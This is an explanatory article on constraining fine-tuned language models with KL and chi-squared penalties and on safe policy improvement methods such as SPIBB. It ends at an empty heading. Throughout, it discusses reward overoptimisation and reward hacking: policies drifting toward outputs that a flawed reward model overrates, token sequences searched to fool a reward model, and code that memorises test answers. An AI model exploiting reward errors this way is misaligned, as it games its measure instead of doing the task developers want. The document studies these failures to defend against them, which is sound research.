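# Constraining fine-tuned language models to a trusted baseline where evidence is weak

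## What are a policy, a baseline and a KL penalty?

Fine-tuning adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that it writes the text its developers want. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring rule grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scoring rule is nearly always an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so most training runs that use a learned scoring rule subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty usually has the same strength for every prompt. Safe policy improvement, a branch of reinforcement learning that works from fixed data, instead departs from a trusted existing system only in situations where the data show that departing helps.

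### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that grades the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "heater on with probability 1 below 70°F, otherwise off". Since both the policy and the world can be random, people usually judge a policy by its expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

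A language model fits this description in two ways, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) sets out both. In the first, the state is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. The model makes one choice per prompt, with probability π(y | x), and the episode ends. In the second, the model chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added to the end. The probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities. If a model writes "Yes" with probability 0.6 and then stops with probability 0.5, the response "Yes" has probability 0.3.

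Which view one takes does not affect expected reward, but it greatly affects any rule that depends on how much evidence there is in a given state. A dataset may contain a dozen responses to the same prompt, but it will almost never contain the same half-written response of two hundred tokens twice.

### Where the reward comes from

Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", such a model might carry on with more questions about capitals, as Lambert points out. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard and adds two more steps. Developers fit a reward model to human judgements, then use reinforcement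 learning to train the language model to score well on it. Lambert says the recipe used about 10,000 examples for the supervised step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Recipes in 2026 have more stages, and some train a separate specialist for each skill before merging them, but they still rely on the same operations.

The raw material for a reward model is pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores by assuming that each response has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that

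P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number, the estimated reward r̂(x, y). Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising −log σ( r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected) ) over all pairs. Nobody directly observes the true reward, which is what the designers want, and the Bradley-Terry r is at best a summary of what annotators like.

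Only differences between the reward model's scores for the same prompt matter, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. Each score is also a single number with no error bar. A score of 2.1 looks the same whether the reward model was trained on thousands of comparisons between similar responses or is extrapolating to a kind of text that no annotator ever read. The comparisons themselves are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two prominent projects.

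For some tasks, developers don't need a learned score. Lambert's example is a question asking for the sum of all primes below 20, where a program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. Code is checked with unit tests, small programs that run the submitted function on known inputs. The reward is 1 if a Fibonacci function returns 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10, and 0 if any test fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, prefers such rewards wherever they are available, because a program gives the same score every time, uses very little computation, and flattery doesn't affect the result. The guide also acknowledges that these rewards mostly can't be used for open-ended helpfulness.

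A checkable reward is still an estimate. A function that stores the three answers above would pass the tests but be useless for every other input. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes some rewards as semi-verifiable. For these, a second language model judges whether a response meets each criterion in a written rubric, and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts.

A single training run can combine several kinds of reward. The developers of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a Chinese open-weight model, merged reasoning, agent and general training into one reinforcement learning stage. They used rule-based rewards for the reasoning and agent tasks, and a model-based grader with prompt-specific rubrics for the general tasks. The reliability of r̂ can therefore vary widely between prompts in the same run.

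### KL divergence, with numbers

To penalise movement one needs a measure of it. The standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence. Write π for the policy in training and π_ref for the reference model, the fixed model from which the penalty measures distance. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

In words: take the log-ratio between the new policy's probability and the reference model's for each response, and average it under the new policy.

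Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. The log-ratios (natural logarithms) are log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for A and log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for B, and their average under the policy is a KL of 0.22. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19, so KL depends on their order and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the order used here, KL is large when training raises a response's probability from near zero. If the reference model had given B a probability of only 0.001, moving it to 0.5 would give a KL of 2.76.

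The penalty for giving up a response is much smaller. A policy that drops B entirely and always answers A has a KL of log(1/0.8), or 0.22, the same as a policy that splits evenly between A and B. The penalty would be no larger if B happened to be the cautious answer that users sometimes needed.

Brown and colleagues show that the KL divergence over whole responses equals the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token, provided later tokens are weighted the same as earlier ones.

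### The objective and its solution

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the objective that remains standard for learned rewards:

maximise E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), averaged over prompts x, with y drawn from π.

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of KL divergence from the baseline. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that training on human preferences and training on checkable answers share this objective and differ only in where r̂ comes from.

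Unusually for a problem of this size, one can write down the exact answer. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r̂, which gives r̂ = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put that back into the objective, and for each prompt it becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions coincide. The maximum is therefore at π = π* and nowhere else.

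Take the two responses again, with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and let the estimated reward be 0 for A and 1 for B. At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544. Dividing by their sum gives 0.60 and 0.40. Smaller values of β push the policy further:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
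| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

As β goes to zero, all the probability ends up on the highest-scoring response that the reference model can produce. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, because without a penalty the optimal model gives only top-scoring answers. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that some recent methods for checkable rewards drop the penalty anyway to allow larger shifts. These methods rely on training to stop well short of that optimum.

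The solution multiplies the old odds of B against A by exp( (r̂(B) − r̂(A)) / β ). Any constant added to both scores cancels, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry training leaves that constant undetermined. But the scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the scores, which is why the 2019 work rescaled its reward model to mean 0 and variance 1.

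In practice, algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) sample responses, score them and slightly adjust the model's parameters, rather than computing π* by listing every response. A trained model therefore only approximates the formula, but the formula is still the best guide to the direction in which training pushes the model.

### What is global about a global penalty

Implementations usually apply the KL penalty token by token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets each token's penalty to β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the reference model's, and adds the estimated reward only at the last token. Brown and colleagues also apply a KL penalty at every token and add the reward model's score only at the end of the response. The penalty is zero for a token to which both models give the same probability, and large for one that the reference model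 would hardly ever write. It therefore varies across tokens and prompts, although β stays the same.

A single β also doesn't keep the policy equally close to the reference model on all prompts. Under the odds formula, the policy moves furthest where the gaps in estimated reward are largest, whether or not those gaps are real. If two prompts have the same reference probabilities and the same scores, the optimal policy is identical for both, even if thousands of comparisons support the scores for one prompt and few or none support the scores for the other. This is because the formula contains r̂, π_ref and β, but no term for the error in r̂.

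Developers take the reward's reliability into account, but only coarsely. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports a fixed β of 0.05, lowered by hand to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models on the grounds that better reward models are harder to overoptimise, meaning that the estimated reward is less likely to keep rising while the true reward falls. At β = 0.05, a one-point error on the Bradley-Terry scale multiplies the odds at the exact optimum by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. DeepSeek's developers found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. A weaker penalty is sensible where answers can be checked, but setting it by domain still treats every prompt within a domain alike.

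Safe policy improvement lets a new policy depart from the baseline, written π0, only in states where there is enough data to show that another action is better. Otherwise, the new policy keeps the baseline's behaviour. The goal is a policy that, with high probability, is at most slightly worse than the baseline.

The baseline π0 and the reference model π_ref have different roles, although Korbak and colleagues use the symbol π0 for their reference model. A baseline is a policy that someone has reason to consider acceptable, ideally because it has done the task for a while and its failures are known. A reference model is whichever frozen copy the developers put into the log-ratio. According to Lambert, this is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. In the KL experiments of *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026),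 it is a frozen copy of the base model. Base models produce offensive, biased and false text, which is much of the reason for fine-tuning them, so a guarantee of being no worse than a base model would be of little use.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that the KL term keeps the policy in the region where the reward model was trained, and so where the reward model's scores are meaningful. This is a good reason to stay near a reference model even when its own answers are poor. Falling back on a model's behaviour when the evidence runs out, however, requires that behaviour to be good enough on the prompts in question.

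## What does one KL penalty for all prompts achieve, and where does it fail?

A KL penalty with one strength for every prompt adds little overhead and prevents a lot of damage. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained language models against a small reward model and graded the results with a larger, more robust one that stood in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37. Models trained without a penalty scored 9.16, and those trained with a well-tuned KL penalty scored 16.81.

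### The case for a single penalty

The main advantage of using one KL penalty for all prompts is that it doesn't require estimating how wrong the reward model is. It requires only the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the baseline assign to the same text, which can be computed with one pass through each model.

The penalty also keeps rare outputs rare if β isn't too small. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can't raise any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4, so a response that the reference model gives one time in a million stays below eight in a million. This helps protect against strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, which is too high to keep such a response rare.

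Korbak and colleagues justify the penalty differently, as Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the strength of the evidence for each possibility and rescales the result to add up to 1. The optimal policy π_ref · exp(r̂/β) / Z has this form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r̂/β) as the evidence. Maximising the KL-penalised objective therefore approximates the posterior. On this view, developers first choose the distribution of text they want and then consider how closely a network can match it. For example, if they want a chatbot that never swears, they can define the target by setting the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and rescaling the rest.

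In an ordinary Bayesian update, however, ten thousand observations would move the prior much further than four, and exp(r̂/β) carries no such weighting.

### The improvement bounds

The idea of improving a policy in small, safe steps is older than language models. Changing a policy changes which states it reaches, so value estimates collected under the old policy may be wrong for the new one. To limit this error, Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) follows the old policy with probability 1 − α and a greedier policy with probability α. The predicted gain grows in proportion to α, but the possible loss from visiting different states grows only with α², so if any gain is possible, a small enough step will achieve some of it.

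Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to arbitrary policies. Their method, TRPO, rests on this bound:

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − [ 4εγ / (1 − γ)² ] · D².

J is the expected total reward. L is a prediction of J that assumes the new policy will visit each state as often as the old one did. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the old policy's average in that state, and ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. D is the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between action probabilities) between the two policies in any state. A similar bound holds for the mixtures of conservative policy iteration, with α in place of D and 2 in place of 4. D² is never more than the largest KL divergence in any state,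 so a penalty on that KL also guarantees improvement.

The original theory limits change in every state separately, so a large change in a single state is enough to ruin the guarantee. Schulman and colleagues found one constraint per state impractical to enforce, so they limited the average KL over states instead, which worked about as well in their experiments. They also dropped the theoretical coefficient, which is 39,600 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, because it makes steps tiny. Later work gave partial theoretical support for using the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved an improvement bound that penalises average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derived a worst-case limit on how much performance a step with bounded average KL can lose.

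*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still cites the TRPO bound as motivation for language-model training, but the bound gives only weak support for the usual KL penalty. The bound measures distance from the most recent policy, whereas the usual penalty measures distance from a fixed reference model. And if a language model makes a single choice per prompt, that choice affects no later states. Laidlaw and colleagues treat this as the case γ = 0, in which the subtracted term vanishes and the bound gives no reason to stay close to the old model. The bound also assumes exact advantages, so it leaves out error in r̂, which is the real reason to stay close.

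### Two prompts with the same β

Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5. On both prompts, the estimated reward of B is 1 higher than that of A. This estimate comes from 10,000 observations for one prompt and 4 for the other.

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, so the probability of B rises to 7.39/8.39 = 0.881 on both prompts. The KL divergence is 0.33 for both, so they also incur the same penalty. If the estimate from 4 observations has the wrong sign and B is actually worse by 1, the policy loses 0.38 of true reward on that prompt relative to the baseline.

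Changing β doesn't solve this, because no single value suits both prompts. A β of about 5 holds the poorly supported prompt to a cautious 0.55, but it also holds the well-supported prompt to 0.55, which loses most of a gain that 10,000 observations support.

### How far can the policy move?

Early experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to compare true and estimated reward over whole training runs. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d · (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on factors such as the reward model's size and data. As d increases, the gold reward rises, flattens and then falls, even as the estimated reward keeps climbing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve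 fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

These curves show that a run can go too far, but not how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive this relationship in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by modelling the true rewards of responses as draws from a normal distribution. Raising the mean by g standard deviations requires a KL of at least g²/2, so a KL budget of K allows an improvement of at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m normal draws is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, K). In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula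 explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, log(pM), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues use the same p for every prompt. But by the same reasoning, a prompt with thousands of relevant comparisons should probably have a larger budget than one with a handful. The theory is for large counts, though, so it isn't a reliable way to set an exact budget for a prompt with 4 observations.

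### Heavy-tailed reward error

The normal distribution is an optimistic assumption because it makes extreme values very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when reward errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high estimated reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

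Suppose the reference model's responses score above t with probability 1/t². A new policy copies the reference model, except that it produces these extreme responses with probability 10/t. This raises the average estimated reward by more than 10, whatever the value of t, while the KL divergence shrinks from 0.08 at t = 1,000 to 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. If the extreme scores come from error, users gain nothing, because nearly every response is still one that the reference model would have written. If the probability of scoring above t instead falls exponentially with t, the extreme responses are so rare that making them this likely requires a KL divergence of about 10, even for very large t.

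Kwa and colleagues also have a result that supports the penalty. If error and true quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing β makes the true quality of the optimal policy grow without bound. They admit that error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

Which case applies has to be tested. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that would fool the reward model. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 and gain only 0.026 in estimated reward. These results are reassuring for the models they tested, but those models are small and now old. A bounded reward, such as a unit-test score of 0 or 1, can't produce this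 failure, although it can still be wrong.

### Poor coverage and the chi-squared remedy

A KL penalty can also fail without heavy tails. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* with an example that has one prompt and four responses, two of which are too rare to appear in the data. The two candidates for the reward model are the true reward function and one that swaps the scores of the rare responses.

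Take a dataset of ten comparisons. About one dataset in eight will contain neither rare response, and then both candidates fit the data equally well. Suppose the reward model settles on the wrong one. At β = 0.2 the optimal policies are:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | With KL | With chi-squared and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
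| Rare, good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Rare, bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Common, bad | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | | | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The KL policy puts more than half its probability on a response that never appeared in the data, and ends up worse than the reference model. Raising β to 0.5 brings the policy up to 0.33, so careful tuning helps here. But Huang and colleagues also construct problems where no β works well, because small values let the policy follow the error and large values keep it from making gains that the data support.

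The last column uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref under the new policy, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly when a policy favours something the reference model rarely produces. The chi-squared divergence also has a direct connection to reward error. The average error under the new policy equals the average under the reference model of (π/π_ref) × error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

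average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error under π_ref).

Reward models train on responses from the reference model or something close to it, so training reduces the error on the right-hand side. The factor √(1 + χ²) limits how much larger the error can get when the policy moves away from the reference model, and KL gives no comparable limit.

Huang and colleagues build this into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and trains the policy on preference pairs. DPO turns the KL solution around, so that β log(π/π_ref) plays the part of the reward, and puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula. With z = π/π_ref, its loss for each pair is

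−log σ( β log z(chosen) − β log z(rejected) ).

The new method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the factor by which fine-tuning changes a response's probability, and clips the difference between the two responses' terms. The added z comes from the chi-squared penalty and dominates log z when z is large. With rewards between 0 and R, a response's probability can now grow by a factor of only about 1 + R/β, instead of exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 21 rather than nearly 500 million.

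χPO provably does about as well as any policy that the reference model covers adequately, including the reference model itself. However, the ideal β depends on unknown quantities, and the error bound contains a factor of e^(2R).

In a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO's advantage over DPO was largest with a small β and several passes through the data. At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, χPO's summaries won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO's won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes at the same β, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO still won 51.6%, while DPO won 0.5%.

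Laidlaw and colleagues arrive at the same divergence from a different starting point. They assume only that estimated and true rewards have some correlation ρ on the reference model's own behaviour. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the reference model, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( estimated gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ).

With a correlation of 0.8 and an estimated gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is guaranteed to be positive as long as χ² is below 2.8. In the language-model experiment, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81. That gap of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.27 spread between KL runs, so the two penalties barely differ when both are well tuned. The theory supports χ² more strongly than the experiments do.

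The difference was larger in simulations with many steps. In one, a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients, and the estimated reward puts too much weight on the drug's cost. A policy can stay close to the starting policy at each step by giving slightly less insulin, and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising divergence between the states and actions that the two policies reach improved on the starting policy, but penalising KL between their action probabilities did not. The two penalties are equivalent for a model that writes one reply, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools over many turns.

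Chi-squared doesn't fix the two-prompt problem. χPO measures how often the reference model produces a response, and in that example the reference model produces B half the time on both prompts. With the same scores, χPO at β = 0.5 raises the probability of B to 0.74 on both prompts. That is more cautious than 0.881, but the prompt with 4 observations gets no more caution than the prompt with 10,000. Correlation has a similar limitation, because a reward model can correlate well with the truth over all prompts and be useless on a few of them.

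### Coverage collapse and reference resets

The results so far describe the best policy under a penalty, but training also has to reach that policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) proves that this can take exponentially long even when the reward is perfect and the starting model is good.

The coverage constant is the average number of samples a model needs to produce a best response. The theorem uses a single prompt, on which the starting model's constant is at most 6, so drawing 20 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one would succeed at least 97% of the time. Yet REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and its relatives descend, can make the best response exponentially rare before making it likely. Before the policy gets within ε of the best reward, its coverage constant reaches order exp(1/√ε), up to a constant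 factor in the exponent, and the number of training steps is at least proportional to that. The result holds with exact gradients and for any fixed KL coefficient, including zero.

REINFORCE can make the best response less likely. It raises a response's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose the best response has probability 0.17 and reward 1, a nearly-as-good one has probability 0.70 and reward 0.9, and a bad one has probability 0.13 and reward 0. The average reward is then 0.80. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.034, while the nearly-as-good one's rises at 0.07 because that response is much more common. As a result, the best response's probability falls even though average reward rises. Once the best response is rare, it contributes little to the gradient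 and recovers very slowly.

A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it has to be weak. A strong penalty would keep the policy too close to the starting model to get within ε of the best reward. A penalty weak enough to let the policy get that close doesn't pull it back strongly until the best response has become exponentially rare.

The solution is to use a strong penalty and periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. Each round then makes a small, easy improvement, and these add up. For a PPO variant with resets, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows only as about 1/ε³. Their full proofs cover single replies, not long agentic tasks, from a simplified class of models with fixed features.

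Resetting the reference policy after each round lets the model move far from a trusted baseline. If each round reaches its optimum, t rounds at strength β produce the same policy as one round at β/t. In the two-prompt example with β = 0.5, the probability of B rises from 0.881 after one round to 0.982 after two and 0.99995 after five. The second round looks cautious because its policy has a KL of only 0.07 from the previous one. But by then the policy almost always answers B on both prompts, and no term in the objective measures its distance from the original. This movement is an improvement if the reward is correct, as the theorem assumes, but if the reward is wrong, each round adds to the previous round's mistake.

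### What developers do now

Developers differ on whether to use a KL penalty and whether to reset its reference model during training. InstructGPT kept the reference fixed. According to Huang and colleagues' account of published recipes, DeepSeek-R1 resets it, as does ProRL, a method for unusually long reinforcement learning runs. ProRL found that the penalty to a fixed reference can come to dominate the objective and slow learning. Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 have no explicit KL term. Their squared-error objective fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the most recent one to the reward, which has a similar effect to a KL penalty with resets. Olmo and Open-Reasoner-Zero omit the penalty.

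Resetting the reference model or omitting the KL penalty is harder to justify when the reward is learned than when answers can be checked, because the policy can then move far towards outputs that the learned reward wrongly scores highly.

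## How does safe policy improvement decide where to depart from the baseline?

Safe policy improvement is meant for organisations, such as hospitals or online shops, that have followed some policy for years and kept records of the results. They want to train a better policy from these records but can't try it out first. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives examples of why a bad update would be harmful. Software that runs on many separate devices is hard to patch quickly, and the effects of a new medical treatment or farming method may take years to appear.

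### The offline problem

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the rewards. Let M* be the true MDP, whose probabilities nobody knows, and let J(π, M) be the expected total reward of policy π in MDP M, with later rewards discounted by γ. The learner gets a fixed dataset and the baseline π0, and must return a policy π for which

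J(π, M*) ≥ J(π0, M*) − ζ

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ζ is the loss that the organisation will tolerate, and δ is the accepted risk of a larger one. Returning π0 unchanged always meets this demand, so the difficulty is in improving on π0 while still meeting it.

The simplest approach is to estimate the MDP from the frequencies in the data and find the best policy for that estimate, M̂. If someone tried an action twice in some state and it succeeded both times, its success rate in M̂ is 100%. Optimisation then favours that action over one that succeeded 95 times out of 100. This is the offline version of a language model moving towards responses that its reward model overrates.

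Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, addressed the problem that policies often perform differently than their designers expected. Their percentile criterion judges a policy by the result it achieves with high confidence, given what the data leave uncertain. Laroche and colleagues use the criterion to compare policies with a baseline. Suppose the data leave 100 equally plausible MDPs, and δ = 0.05. A policy is acceptable if it performs at most ζ worse than the baseline in at least 95 of them, and the criterion selects the acceptable policy with the highest average reward over all 100.

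The hard part is finding that policy. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes optimising the percentile criterion as NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time.

### Robust baseline regret

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) replaces the probabilities over MDPs with a set of MDPs that very probably contains the true one. For each state s and action a, an error function e(s, a) limits how far the true transition probabilities can be from the estimated ones. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, which is at most 2. e(s, a) shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data halves it.

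Petrik and colleagues use a small example to show that it is far too strict to accept a new policy only if its worst result over this set is better than the baseline's best result. In the example, the new policy earns 1 point on its first move and the baseline earns 0. Both policies then reach a state where they act identically and the outcome is either +10 or −10, but the data are too weak to tell which. The new policy's worst total is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the test rejects the new policy, even though it is 1 point better whichever outcome is real.

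Their solution is to compare the two policies in the same MDP:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over all M in the set, of J(π, M) − J(π0, M).

They call this minimising robust baseline regret. Uncertainty that affects both policies equally now cancels out. The baseline scores zero, so the best policy never scores below zero and is safe whenever the set contains the true MDP. The solution can also follow the baseline in some states and depart from it in others, whereas earlier methods accepted or rejected a new policy as a whole.

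Sometimes the best policy has to be random. In another of their examples, one action beats the baseline by 1 point in the first of two possible MDPs and ties with it in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with a coin flip guarantees an average gain of half a point in either MDP.

This problem is NP-hard too, and so is the smaller task of finding the worst MDP for one given policy. That MDP has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, even though the two policies share many transitions. The problem becomes tractable if the transitions under the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline's reward is then the same in every MDP in the set. Petrik and colleagues turn this into an approximate algorithm by setting the error for the baseline's actions to zero. In a simulated battery-trading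 task, where the baseline used a simplified model of energy prices, this algorithm gave the largest improvement for most dataset sizes.

The approximation is reasonable if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, because the data then contain many examples of that action. But Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes every action some of the time, the approximation assumes no errors anywhere. The algorithm would then find the best policy for M̂, with no protection against flukes in the data.

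### SPIBB step by step

Laroche and colleagues' own method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), gives up on finding the best safe policy. It searches only among policies that copy the baseline wherever the data are too few. "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline and has nothing to do with the statistical method of resampling data. The main version, Πb-SPIBB, works as follows:

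1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the dataset.
2. Put every pair that occurs fewer than N∧ times into the bootstrapped set. N∧ is a threshold that the user chooses.
3. For each pair in that set, give the action the same probability as the baseline does.
4. In each state, add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions, and give the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest estimated value.
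5. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

The last step is necessary because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards. If each episode has only one choice, one pass is enough.

The table shows a state with three actions and a threshold of N∧ = 10. It also includes a variant called Π≤b-SPIBB, which may lower the probability of a rarely sampled action but never raise it above the baseline's.

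| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Samples | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| **Estimated values, case one** | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Πb-SPIBB | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Estimated values, case two** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Πb-SPIBB | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In case one, ordinary optimisation would always take action 3, based on three samples. Πb-SPIBB keeps that action's probability at 0.2 and moves action 1's probability to action 2. This raises the expected value by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 if the two well-sampled estimates are right. The true value of action 3 does not affect the gain, because the old and new policies take it equally often.

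In case two, action 3 has a low estimated value. Π≤b-SPIBB drops it and raises the policy's estimated value to 2, while Πb-SPIBB keeps it and gets 1.6. But the low estimate also comes from only three samples. If the true value of action 3 were 5, Πb-SPIBB would earn 2.6 and the baseline 2.1, while Π≤b-SPIBB would earn only 2.

SPIBB can also treat the prompt with 10,000 reward observations differently from the prompt with 4, which a single KL penalty could not. With N∧ = 10 and the 10,000 observations spread over both responses, SPIBB always gives the higher-scoring response B on the first prompt and keeps the baseline's even split between A and B on the second. If the estimate from 4 observations has the wrong sign, the SPIBB policy loses nothing, whereas the KL-penalised policy lost 0.38.

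The rule is crude in other ways. Once two actions have passed the threshold, an estimated advantage of 0.001 shifts as much probability as an advantage of 1. Πb-SPIBB also can't change anything in a state unless at least two actions there pass, because a single well-sampled action only gets its own probability back. And if the baseline collected the data, an action it never takes has a count of zero and stays at probability zero, so SPIBB can shift probability between actions the baseline already takes fairly often but can't discover new behaviour.

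Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, think the all-or-nothing threshold may be too conservative, and they allow small changes to uncertain actions. They also explain why methods such as TRPO and PPO don't solve the offline problem. Staying close to a fixed baseline everywhere is too conservative, while staying close only to the most recent policy eventually leads to the same policy as optimising M̂ with no constraint. Similarly, repeatedly resetting a KL penalty's reference model lets a language model drift.

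### The safety theorem

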